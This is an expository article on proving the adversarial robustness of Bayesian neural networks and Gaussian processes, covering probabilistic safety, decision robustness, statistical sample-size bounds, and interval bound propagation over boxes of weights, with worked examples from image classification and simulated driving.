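# Certifying the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes

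## Bayesian models under perturbed inputs, and what a certificate states

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve images. For example, changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier misidentify a speed-limit sign it previously recognised. Researchers in computer vision drew wide attention to the problem in 2013. Since then, some researchers have built attacks, which search for harmful changes, and others have tried to prove that no harmful change exists within a stated range. Such a proof is called a certificate of robustness. It covers every input in the range, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change.

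Most certificates concern ordinary neural networks, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed once training ends. Bayesian models instead assign probabilities to many candidate functions. A Bayesian neural network does this through a probability distribution over its weights, while a Gaussian process puts the distribution directly over functions. Engineers want such models for driving, medicine and aviation because disagreement among the candidates measures the model's uncertainty. Having many candidates also makes "the model is robust" ambiguous. It could mean that most of the candidates are robust, or that the single answer computed by averaging them is robust, and a model can have either property without the other.

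Much of the work on proving these properties began in Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated the probability that a network drawn from the model is vulnerable to attack. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the estimate with a proven lower bound. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, addressed Gaussian processes. Matthew Wicker has since moved to Imperial College London, Andrea Patanè to Trinity College Dublin and Luca Laurenti to TU Delft. In 2024 Wicker et al. still credited FUN2MODEL, the European Research Council project that had funded their early work at Oxford.

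### The input region and the safe set

Two sets define a robustness question. The first is the input region $T$, which contains every perturbed input for which the guarantee must hold. It is usually a box around a test point $x^*$, in which each coordinate may differ from that of $x^*$ by at most $\epsilon$. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, $T$ is a box in 784 dimensions. If the perturbations form some other shape, a proof for a box that encloses the shape also covers the shape. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the failure may come from the corners that the box added.

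The safe set $S$ contains the acceptable outputs. The Oxford papers describe it by linear constraints,

$$S = \{\,y : Cy + d \ge 0\,\},$$

where $y$ is the vector of outputs, $C$ is a matrix, $d$ is a vector, and every row must come out at zero or more. Take a classifier with three classes that assigns the scores $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose class 1 is correct. "The predicted class does not change" means that $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0$ and $y_1 - y_3 \ge 0$, which is the safe set with

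$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each rival class has one row, with $+1$ for the true class and $-1$ for the rival. The scores $(2.0, 1.5, -1.0)$ give $(0.5, 3.0)$ and are safe. If a perturbation raises the second score to 2.3, the first value becomes $-0.3$ and the output is outside $S$. Setting both entries of $d$ to $-0.1$ requires a lead of at least 0.1 over each rival, which also rules out ties.

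Regression, where the model predicts a number, can be handled the same way. In a small example, Wicker and colleagues train a model on 50 noisy observations of $y = x^3$. They let the input range over $T = [-0.2, 0.2]$ and accept any output in $S = [-5, 5]$, which gives the two constraints $y + 5 \ge 0$ and $-y + 5 \ge 0$.

This set-up assigns no probabilities to the inputs in $T$, so the guarantee has to hold at the worst of them, however rare. Cardelli and colleagues object to assuming a distribution over inputs and measuring how often the model fails, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. The measured failure rate could therefore be near zero even if an attacker can find a failure every time.

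### Bayesian neural networks

Write $f^w(x)$ for the output of a network with weight vector $w$ on input $x$. Ordinary training searches for one good $w$. Bayesian training starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$, chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training set $\mathcal{D}$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, measures how well the network with weights $w$ fits the data. The result, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, is the posterior. Weight vectors that fit the data badly lose almost all their probability, while those that fit about equally well all keep some. Networks drawn from the posterior make similar predictions where the data determine the function, but their predictions may differ elsewhere.

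The model predicts by averaging over the posterior. In classification, the softmax function turns each network's scores into positive class probabilities that sum to one and preserve the order of the scores. The model's probability for class $i$ is the average of the $i$-th softmax output over all weight vectors, weighted by posterior probability.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, because the network's output depends non-linearly on its weights. Practitioners use an approximate posterior instead, and two ways of building one are common in the certification literature.

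Variational inference (VI) picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which the weights are independent and each has its own mean and variance. The search adjusts these means and variances to minimise a measure of divergence from the true posterior. Standard methods for training networks can do this, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that there are twice as many parameters to learn. The result is a distribution with an explicit formula, so one can draw weight vectors from it and calculate the exact probability, under this distribution, that the weights fall in a given box.

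Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not assume that the posterior has a particular shape. It takes a long sequence of random steps through the space of weights, using equations of motion from physics to make the steps large. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In practice, it stops after finitely many steps and returns a list of weight vectors. The model is then that list, for example 100 networks with a probability of 0.01 each.

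### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions such that the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, often zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ determine the process. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A typical kernel is large for inputs close together and falls towards zero with distance, so nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

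For regression with Gaussian noise the posterior is again a Gaussian process, and its mean and variance have exact formulas. With a prior mean of zero, noise variance $\sigma^2$, training outputs $\mathbf{y}$, the matrix $K$ of kernel values between training inputs, and the vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs,

$$\bar\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x).$$

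Suppose there is one training observation, with output 2, noise variance 0.25 and $k(x,x) = 1$, and write $k$ for the kernel value between $x$ and the training input. The posterior mean is then $1.6k$ and the posterior variance is $1 - 0.8k^2$. At the training input, where $k = 1$, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.2. Far away, where $k$ is close to 0, they return to their prior values of 0 and 1. In regression, the decision is the posterior mean.

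In classification, the posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian, because the model passes the Gaussian process through a function that turns real numbers into class probabilities. Patanè and colleagues use Gaussian approximations to the posterior, including two standard ones, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. The approximate mean and variance keep the form above with different constants, and the model predicts the class whose probability, averaged over the approximate posterior, is highest.

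### Two properties that come apart

Probabilistic robustness asks about the candidates one at a time. Wicker and colleagues introduced it under the name probabilistic safety and define it as

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \text{Prob}_{w}\big(f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\big),$$

with $w$ drawn from the posterior. The phrase "for all $x \in T$" stands inside the probability. One draws a network first, and an adversary who can see that network then looks for the worst input in $T$. The network counts as safe only if the adversary finds nothing. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of the posterior that survives this test, and a user who wants a verdict has to choose a threshold for it, such as 0.98. For a Gaussian process the definition is the same, with a random function in place of $f^w$.

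Decision robustness concerns the whole model's final answer. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines a decision as robust if, after averaging over the posterior, it is acceptable for every $x$ in $T$. The decision is the class with the highest average probability in classification and the average output in regression. Both follow from standard loss functions, and other losses lead to other decisions. Under absolute-error loss, for instance, the best single prediction is the median. The adversary has to find one input in $T$ that makes the averaged model's decision unacceptable. Decision robustness over $T$ is therefore a yes-or-no property rather than a proportion.

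Neither property implies the other. Consider a two-class problem and a model made of three equally likely networks. Each network fails at a different one of the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ in $T$ and does well elsewhere. The entries below are the probabilities of the true class.

| | at $a$ | at $b$ | at $c$ | elsewhere in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
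| Network 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

Every network has an adversarial example, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. The average never falls below 0.63, so the decision is correct throughout $T$. (The output of a real network varies continuously, and each failure would fill a small patch around its input. The figures stand as long as the patches do not overlap.)

Now suppose 60% of the posterior consists of networks that are safe by a small margin, giving the true class a probability of 0.55 everywhere in $T$. The other 40% all misclassify the same input in $T$, giving the true class a probability of 0.05 there. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.6. At that input, the average probability of the true class is $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.35$, the other class gets 0.65, and the decision is wrong. A majority of safe networks does not guarantee a correct decision,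 because the average depends on how confident each network is as well as which class it favours.

The two properties are still related. Wicker and colleagues note that $P_{\text{safe}}$ can never exceed the probability of a safe output at any single input in $T$. It can be much lower, as in the table, where at least two of the three networks are right at each input but none is right at every input. Wicker and colleagues also relate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to the average. If "safe" means that some non-negative output, such as a class probability, exceeds a positive level $a$, then the average of that output is at least $a P_{\text{safe}}$ everywhere in $T$. In the second example $a$ is 0.5, so the average must be at least 0.3, which is consistent with the 0.35 found there but too low to guarantee the correct decision. If 60% of the networks had instead given the true class a probability above 0.9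 throughout $T$, its average would have been more than 0.54, enough to win between two classes. The implication does hold when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, because nearly every network then prefers the true class at every input in $T$, and so does their average.

Which property to certify depends on the use. To show that predictions stay correct, Wicker and colleagues recommend certifying decision robustness, since users act on the decision. They bound each class's average probability over all of $T$ and check that the lower bound for the true class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, with every pixel value free to move by 2/255 of its range, the lower bound for "speed limit" against "warning sign" was 0.81, so no perturbation within that range can change the decision. $P_{\text{safe}}$ suits questions about the model's uncertainty. If the input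 is unlike anything in the training set, a proof that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is low for every class shows that the networks do not all predict the same class.

### Why verifiers for fixed weights do not suffice

Earlier programs for certifying ordinary networks take one weight vector as given and follow the region $T$ through the layers, for instance by carrying an interval for each neuron. Even for a single network, deciding the question exactly is NP-complete, so no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks, each with probability zero, so a proof about any finite number of them adds nothing to a guaranteed lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The proof has to cover whole regions of weights. Inside such a region, the weights and the incoming signal both vary, and the verifier must bound their product at each layer, which verifiers for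 fixed weights never have to do. Verifying only the network at the average weights is not enough, because its output can differ from the average output. For example, take two equally likely networks that compute $w_2 w_1 x$, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to $-1$. Both return $x$, so their average output is $x$, but the network at the average weights returns 0.

HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of networks, so a verifier can compute $P_{\text{safe}}$ by checking each network separately. Separate checks are not enough to settle decision robustness, because the worst input can differ between networks, while the averaged model evaluates every network on the same input. In the table above, the worst case is 0.1 for each of the three networks, so averaging the worst cases gives 0.1, but the true minimum of the average is 0.63.

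Methods for Gaussian processes do not transfer to Bayesian neural networks either, because they rely on the output being Gaussian. The output of a Bayesian neural network generally is not, even when its weights are. Very wide networks do approach Gaussian processes, but Cardelli and colleagues warn that applying a Gaussian process guarantee to such a network introduces an error that nobody can compute. Techniques for Bayesian neural networks work on the weights, so they do not apply to Gaussian processes, which have none.

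### Sound and statistical bounds

There are two kinds of guarantee about $P_{\text{safe}}$. A statistical bound comes from random samples. One draws networks from the posterior, checks each of them over the whole of $T$, and reports the share that passed, together with an error $\theta$ and a failure probability $\gamma$. In the notation of Cardelli and colleagues, who apply this to the probability that a network fails, the estimate $\hat p$ of the true value $p$ satisfies

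$$\text{Prob}\big(|\hat p - p| > \theta\big) \le \gamma.$$

With $\theta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the reported share is within 0.05 of the true share in at least 99% of runs. A reported share of 0.93 therefore means that the true share lies between 0.88 and 0.98, unless the run is one of the exceptions. The randomness comes only from sampling the networks. If the check on each network is a proof, it covers every input in $T$.

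A sound bound consists of two numbers that are certain to enclose $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the model analysed. Wicker and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses may require sound bounds, because a statistical bound has some probability of being wrong. Sound bounds may be loose, however. The interval from 0 to 1 is always sound but uninformative, and a lower bound of 0.3 means only that the method could prove no more, so the true value may be higher. Many methods for computing sound bounds also draw weights at random, but only to choose which regions of weights to examine, so an unlucky draw loosens the bound without making it false.

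A user of the statistical method can set $\gamma$ to one in a million by drawing more samples, and will often get a much narrower interval than any sound method gives. Whether the remaining one-in-a-million chance of failure matters depends on the application, but in many applications it is probably smaller than the doubt about whether the posterior itself is right.

### Which posterior a certificate is about

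In all these definitions, $w$ is drawn from the posterior, which for neural networks is only known approximately. Wicker and colleagues state that their $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ denotes the distribution estimated by VI or HMC. A "sound" certificate is therefore guaranteed to hold only for the approximate posterior. Gaussian process regression is the exception, because its posterior can be computed exactly when the noise is Gaussian and the kernel is fixed.

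Gillis and Trappenberg report that studies which ran HMC on the full training set to obtain a reference posterior, using a great deal of computation, found that less demanding approximations often differ from it substantially. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks with a single hidden layer to 500 noisy observations of a one-dimensional curve. When the hidden layer had 1,000 or more sigmoid units, which map their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, the predictions from mean-field VI reverted to the prior. The optimiser was not at fault, because earlier theory had established that for very wide networks of this type even the best independent-weight Gaussian reverts to the prior, although the exact posterior does not. A certificate for such an approximation could be sound and still describe a model that had learned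 almost nothing from its data.

HMC did not collapse in this way, and it was more accurate than VI at every width tested. But it is slow. Going from one hidden layer to six multiplied the training time by more than 15 with one type of unit and by more than 30 with the other. HMC also has trouble exploring a posterior with many separate peaks, which may be why its error bands were too narrow. On inputs outside the training range, the wider networks' bands missed the true curve almost everywhere. These are toy problems, and the out-of-range test was deliberately extreme, so the figures are not necessarily typical. They do show that a finite run of HMC also cannot be relied on to match the exact posterior.

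$P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability of a set of weights, so its values under the approximate and exact posteriors differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any one set. A bound on this distance would therefore extend a guarantee from the approximate posterior to the exact one. If the distance were at most 0.05, a certified 0.90 for the approximate posterior would guarantee at least 0.85 for the exact one. But the distance depends on the exact posterior, which cannot be computed, and VI minimises a different measure of divergence and does not provide this one.

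Even an exact posterior would depend on the choice of prior, likelihood and training set, and a certificate also depends on the choice of $T$. If $T$ is a box of small pixel changes, the certificate does not cover a sign that is tilted or half covered in snow. Patanè and colleagues define robustness as invariance, meaning that the decision anywhere in $T$ equals the decision at $x^*$. This does not require the decision to be correct, so if the model misreads the original image, the certificate proves that it misreads every image in the box.

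## Estimating robustness by sampling networks from the posterior

A network drawn from the posterior has fixed weights, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Cardelli and colleagues base their statistical bound on such checks. They estimate $p$, the probability that a network from the posterior is vulnerable, as the share of sampled networks that fail somewhere in $T$. As in an opinion poll, the error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the population.

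The method uses two definitions of failure. Under the first, a network fails if its softmax output somewhere in $T$ differs from its own output at $x^*$ by more than a chosen amount. Under the second, it fails if the predicted class changes. For the second definition, the method picks the class at $x^*$ at random, using the network's own class probabilities, so a network that is undecided between two classes is likely to count as a failure even if its output barely moves.

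### Checking each network with a verifier or an attack

The verifier in the 2019 experiments computes bounds on the network's output over $T$ and finds the inputs at which the output of interest is lowest and highest. One of these inputs is the worst case, so testing the property there is enough. The alternative is to run an attack on each sampled network, following the gradient of the network's output towards inputs that make the correct class less likely.

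A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, so when the method uses an attack as its check, it estimates only how often the attack succeeds, and $p$ may be higher. Suppose the sampling error is 0.05 and the attack breaks 12% of the sampled networks. Then, barring an unlucky sample, at least 7% of the posterior is vulnerable, but the true figure could be as high as 100%.

Many verifiers err in the opposite direction by sometimes failing to prove that a robust network is robust. If such a verifier proves 70% of the sampled networks safe, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.65. Running both checks on the same networks would place $P_{\text{safe}}$ between 0.65 and 0.93, and the failure probabilities of the two estimates would add.

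### How many networks to draw

By the Chernoff bound, the estimate is within $\theta$ of the true probability, except with probability at most $\gamma$, if the number of networks satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For $\theta = \gamma = 0.05$, $\ln(40)/(2\theta^2) \approx 3.689/0.005 \approx 737.8$, which rounds up to 738 networks. The number of networks rises much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Halving $\theta$ to 0.025 raises it to 2,952, while cutting $\gamma$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises it only to 2,902.

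The bound assumes independent draws, which are easy to get with VI. Successive weight vectors from HMC are correlated, so one should draw at random from the finished list of samples, and the guarantee then applies to that list.

The number 738 is enough whatever the true probability is, and for that reason it is often wasteful. Yes-or-no answers vary most when both are equally likely, so a nearly unanimous posterior needs fewer draws. Cardelli and colleagues exploit this with a rule from Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the sequential massart algorithm for statistical model checking*. After each network they compute a confidence interval $[a, b]$ for $p$, which may miss $p$ with probability $\alpha < \gamma$. If $b$ is below one half, sampling can stop once

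$$n > \frac{2}{9\theta^2}\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\Big)\,(3b+\theta)\big(3(1-b)-\theta\big).$$

A similar formula applies when $a$ is above one half, and the number of networks sampled never exceeds the Chernoff number. The paper uses $\theta = \gamma = 0.075$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives a Chernoff number of 292. If the interval lies wholly below 0.1, at most 171 networks are needed. If no network fails and the interval is the standard Clopper–Pearson interval for proportions, sampling stops after 94 networks.

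Recomputing an interval after every draw gives it many chances to miss the true value. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) considers it unsound to sample until a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough. It accepts Jegourel and colleagues' approach as sound in a two-step form, where a first batch of samples determines the size of the second. The rule in the 2019 paper updates after every network, so its true failure probability may be somewhat above the stated 0.075.

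Confidence sequences avoid the problem. They are series of intervals that all contain the true value at once, with a stated probability, so one can check the result after every draw and stop at any time. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) use one to find the class with the highest average probability at a single input. They stop when the lower bound for the leading class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they needed an average of 48.6 networks per image. A fixed sample size needed 136 networks per image to agree as often with a reference average over 1,000 networks. The rule left about 10% of the images undecided after 200 networks. These guarantees don't cover perturbed inputs, but a confidence sequence works for any quantity between 0 and 1, including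 the ones and zeros that a verifier returns.

Even with a fixed sample size, the Chernoff bound can be much looser than necessary. If all 738 networks pass, the bound guarantees only that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.95, while the Clopper–Pearson interval with the same failure probability of 0.05 starts at 0.995.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC and VI with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and treats each resulting network as a draw from an approximate posterior, so sampling takes very little computation.

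They ran the verifier on networks with 512 hidden units, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens in the MNIST dataset. Because the verifier scaled poorly, they let only a small patch of each image vary. They report results for two images. As the box grew or the permitted change in output shrank, the estimated robustness fell gradually under HMC, and less markedly under VI. Under dropout it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, as it would for a single network with fixed weights. The three methods had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

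For all ten digits, they used attacks on 50 test images, which took an average of 120 seconds per image. Dropout again produced values close to 0 or 1. Weak attacks consistently failed against it, but under strong attacks HMC was relatively more robust. The largest model was a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights, trained on two classes of German traffic signs. It was much less robust than the digit networks. HMC was the most robust of the three methods on the signs, sometimes with lower accuracy.

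The statistical methods might make the ranking look like stronger evidence than it is. Every result on ten digits or on traffic signs comes from attacks, so those robustness figures are upper estimates, and a method could score well because its networks are hard to attack with gradients. The HMC network for digits also had a test accuracy of only about 87%, which is low for MNIST.

Better verifiers can replace the 2019 one without any change to the sampling. For networks with fixed weights, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) certifies perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as related methods do, by accepting answers that hold with at least 99% confidence. If such a verifier wrongly passes an unsafe network at most 1% of the time, the probability of passing exceeds $P_{\text{safe}}$ by at most 0.01, so one subtracts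 0.01 from the bound.

### A driving controller

The same sample-size formula works for any event one can simulate repeatedly. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied it to a Bayesian neural network that steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator from a single camera image. One of the two probabilities they estimated, by simulating many drives, is that the car stays safe for a whole drive. They call this probabilistic safety too, but it differs from $P_{\text{safe}}$ because no adversary chooses the images.

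The other is decision confidence, the share of the posterior whose steering angle is close to the one the controller chose. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and half the networks steer left while half steer right. The average angle points at the obstacle, but hardly any network outputs an angle close to it, so decision confidence is near zero and the system can react.

In the collision test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. It slowed down and warned the operator when decision confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control below 0.6. It also slowed down when mutual information, another measure of disagreement among the networks, was high. With a VI posterior in unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the estimated probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error of 0.05. In the conditions it had trained on, the car was safe in every run and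 never handed over control. The rules improved safety by stopping the car when the networks were uncertain, and did not improve its steering.

In a second test, networks trained only in clear conditions steered the car round a roundabout in several kinds of weather. The estimated probability of staying within the safety boundaries was 0.91 for VI, 0.77 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout. Dropout was perfect in the training weather and reached 0.87 before the rainy runs were included, but it failed badly in rain. Michelmore and colleagues attribute HMC's weaker result to the wide spread of its posterior, which took more of the drives outside the boundaries. The method that had looked most robust to strong attacks on images was therefore not the safest in this driving test. All these figures depend on the simulator and the weather conditions tested.

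### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample the inputs as well as the weights. Their tool, RAC-BNN, needs no verifier because each sample is one run of one network on one perturbed input. It uses the resulting outputs in two ways.

First, it approximates the set of possible outputs. The user fixes $L$ directions in the output space, and for each direction the tool records how far the most extreme sample reaches. Together these limits define a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains every sample. If $m$ is the number of outputs and

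$$N \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon_1}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta_1} + m + L\Big),$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta_1$ the polytope misses at most a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of the output distribution. For two outputs, 16 directions and $\epsilon_1 = \beta_1 = 0.05$, this takes 665 samples.

RAC-BNN also estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the stopping rule.) For classification, the score is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class, so it runs from −1 to 1 and a positive score means a mistake. Suppose three quarters of the outcomes score −0.8 and the rest score 0.6. The overall average is −0.45, which looks safe, but the average over the worst quarter is 0.6. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average.

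With probability at least $1-\beta$, the estimated CVaR is guaranteed to be within a chosen distance $H$ of the true one. Estimating CVaR further into the tail requires many more samples. On MNIST with $H = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, Zhang and colleagues need 2,520 samples for the overall average and 38,844 for the worst quarter.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the average and the tail differed greatly. With pixel noise of up to 0.1, the average score was −0.19, but the worst half averaged 0.44 and the worst quarter 0.89, each within 0.1. Rotation and contrast changes gave the same pattern. On MNIST, even the worst quarter stayed close to −1.

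Zhang and colleagues compare RAC-BNN with *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023), which uses dynamic programming to bound the model's average output over an input region. The table gives the width of the certified interval and the computing time, with RAC-BNN set to $H = 0.05$. Kin8nm is a dataset on the movement of a robot arm.

| Task | BNN-DP width | BNN-DP time | RAC-BNN width | RAC-BNN time |
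|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional noisy sine | 0.065 | 6.1 s | 0.1 | 1.6 s |
| Kin8nm | 0.137 | 7.9 s | 0.1 | 1.9 s |
| MNIST | 1.572 | 25.0 s | 0.1 | 4.1 s |

The widths measure different things. BNN-DP's interval has to cover the average output at every input in the region, so it must be at least as wide as the range over which that average varies. RAC-BNN's interval concerns one number, an average over randomly chosen inputs, and the user sets the interval's width in advance. A rare adversarial input hardly affects that number, and neither the polytope nor the CVaR has to include that input. Cardelli and colleagues raised this objection to assuming a distribution over inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) called the output set a "sound approximation" in the preprint, but changed this to "probabilistically sound" in the abstract of the version accepted for the SETTA conference.

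The preprint describes drawing a group of inputs and a group of weight vectors and computing outputs for pairs of them. The formulas require independent outputs, but the outputs are not independent if the same network appears in many pairs. Drawing a new network and a new input for every output avoids this problem.

### Adding noise to cover every input in a ball

Randomised smoothing uses random inputs and still obtains a guarantee for every perturbation up to a given size. It replaces the model with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and combines the predictions. Moving the original input a short distance changes the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, which limits how much the predictions can change. Suppose a noisy prediction at $x$ falls in some output region with probability at least $q$. At any input within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$, the probability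 is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q = 0.99$ and $r = \sigma/2$, the bound is 0.966.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, extend this to models whose predictions are themselves random, including Bayesian neural networks. They group the noisy predictions into clusters, discard outliers, average within each cluster, and then pick a cluster with probability proportional to its size. This avoids averaging left and right turns into a course straight ahead, as in the obstacle example. In a quadrotor control task, the method reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

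The certificate applies only to the smoothed model and covers a weaker adversary than the definition of $P_{\text{safe}}$ does. Its probability bound holds for each perturbed input separately, so the adversary must choose the input before the noise and weights are drawn, whereas $P_{\text{safe}}$ allows a different worst input for every network.

### What sampling buys and what it costs

The sample size given by the Chernoff formula does not depend on the number of weights or the size of the image, so 738 networks are enough for a model with a thousand weights or a billion. The posterior can have any shape, as long as one can sample from it. Because the sample size is fixed, the checks can also run in parallel.

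Each check still takes as much computation as verifying an ordinary network of the same size. At ten minutes per network, the 738 checks for one test image take about five days on one machine. Attacks are faster but don't prove safety.

The chance of error also grows with the number of images. If a user certifies 1,000 images with $\gamma = 0.05$ each, on average up to 50 of the estimates may be off by more than $\theta$. For all 1,000 to be within $\theta$ with probability 0.95, each needs $\gamma = 0.00005$, which raises the number of networks from 738 to 2,120. This is practical if the checks are fast. Very high safety requirements need even more networks. Showing with 95% confidence that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.999 requires 2,995 in a row without a failure. The bounds that Wicker and colleagues compute from boxes of weights have no such chance of error, but they are harder to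 make tight.

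## Bounding the probability of safe behaviour with boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues avoid any chance of error by checking whole sets of networks at once. They take a box of weight vectors, prove that every network in it is safe on the whole of $T$, and calculate how much posterior probability the box holds. This probability is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, and proving that other boxes elsewhere in weight space are safe raises the bound.

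### From safe networks to a set of weights

Let $H$ be the set of all weight vectors whose networks are safe:

$$H = \{\,w : f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for all } x \in T\,\}.$$

A network drawn from the posterior is safe exactly when its weights lie in $H$, so

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \int_H p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Nobody can describe $H$ exactly for a network of useful size, but a lower bound needs only part of it. If $\hat H_1, \dots, \hat H_M$ are boxes that lie inside $H$ and do not overlap, then

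$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\hat H_i) \le P_{\text{safe}}(T,S),$$

where $P(\hat H_i)$ is the posterior probability of the $i$-th box.

Other shapes would also give valid bounds. Boxes are convenient because their probability is easy to calculate when the posterior is a Gaussian with independent weights, as in mean-field VI. Write $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ for the mean and variance of weight $j$, and let the box confine that weight to $[l_j, u_j]$. With $n_w$ weights in total, the probability of the box is

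$$P(\hat H) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_w} \frac12\left(\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - l_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - u_j}{\sqrt{2\Sigma_j}}\right)\right).$$

Here erf is the error function, and each factor is the probability that a normally distributed weight falls between its two limits. If the limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean, the factor is 0.9973. Because the factors multiply, a network with more weights needs a wider box to hold the same probability. If the weights are correlated, the product formula fails and one has to integrate the Gaussian over the box numerically.

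### Interval bound propagation with uncertain weights

To prove that a given box lies inside $H$, Wicker and colleagues use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. They extend it to weights that also lie in intervals.

Neuron $i$ in a layer receives signals $z_j$ from the layer before, multiplies them by weights $W_{ij}$ and adds a bias $b_i$:

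$$\zeta_i = \sum_j W_{ij} z_j + b_i.$$

It then applies an activation function $\sigma$ and passes on $\sigma(\zeta_i)$. Both factors in each product now vary, $W_{ij}$ between $W_{ij}^L$ and $W_{ij}^U$ and $z_j$ between $z_j^L$ and $z_j^U$. For any fixed signal the product is linear in the weight, so its extremes occur at the ends of the weight's interval. The same is true with the roles reversed. The smallest and largest values of the product therefore lie among the four combinations of end points:

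$$t_{ij}^L = \min\{W_{ij}^L z_j^L,\; W_{ij}^U z_j^L,\; W_{ij}^L z_j^U,\; W_{ij}^U z_j^U\},$$

and $t_{ij}^U$ is the maximum of the same four numbers. For example, a weight in $[-0.5, 1]$ and a signal in $[2, 3]$ give the products $-1$, $2$, $-1.5$ and $3$, so the interval is $[-1.5, 3]$. All four are necessary because the signs decide which combination is the extreme one.

Adding the lower ends and the lower limit of the bias gives the lower limit for the neuron,

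$$\zeta_i^L = \sum_j t_{ij}^L + b_i^L,$$

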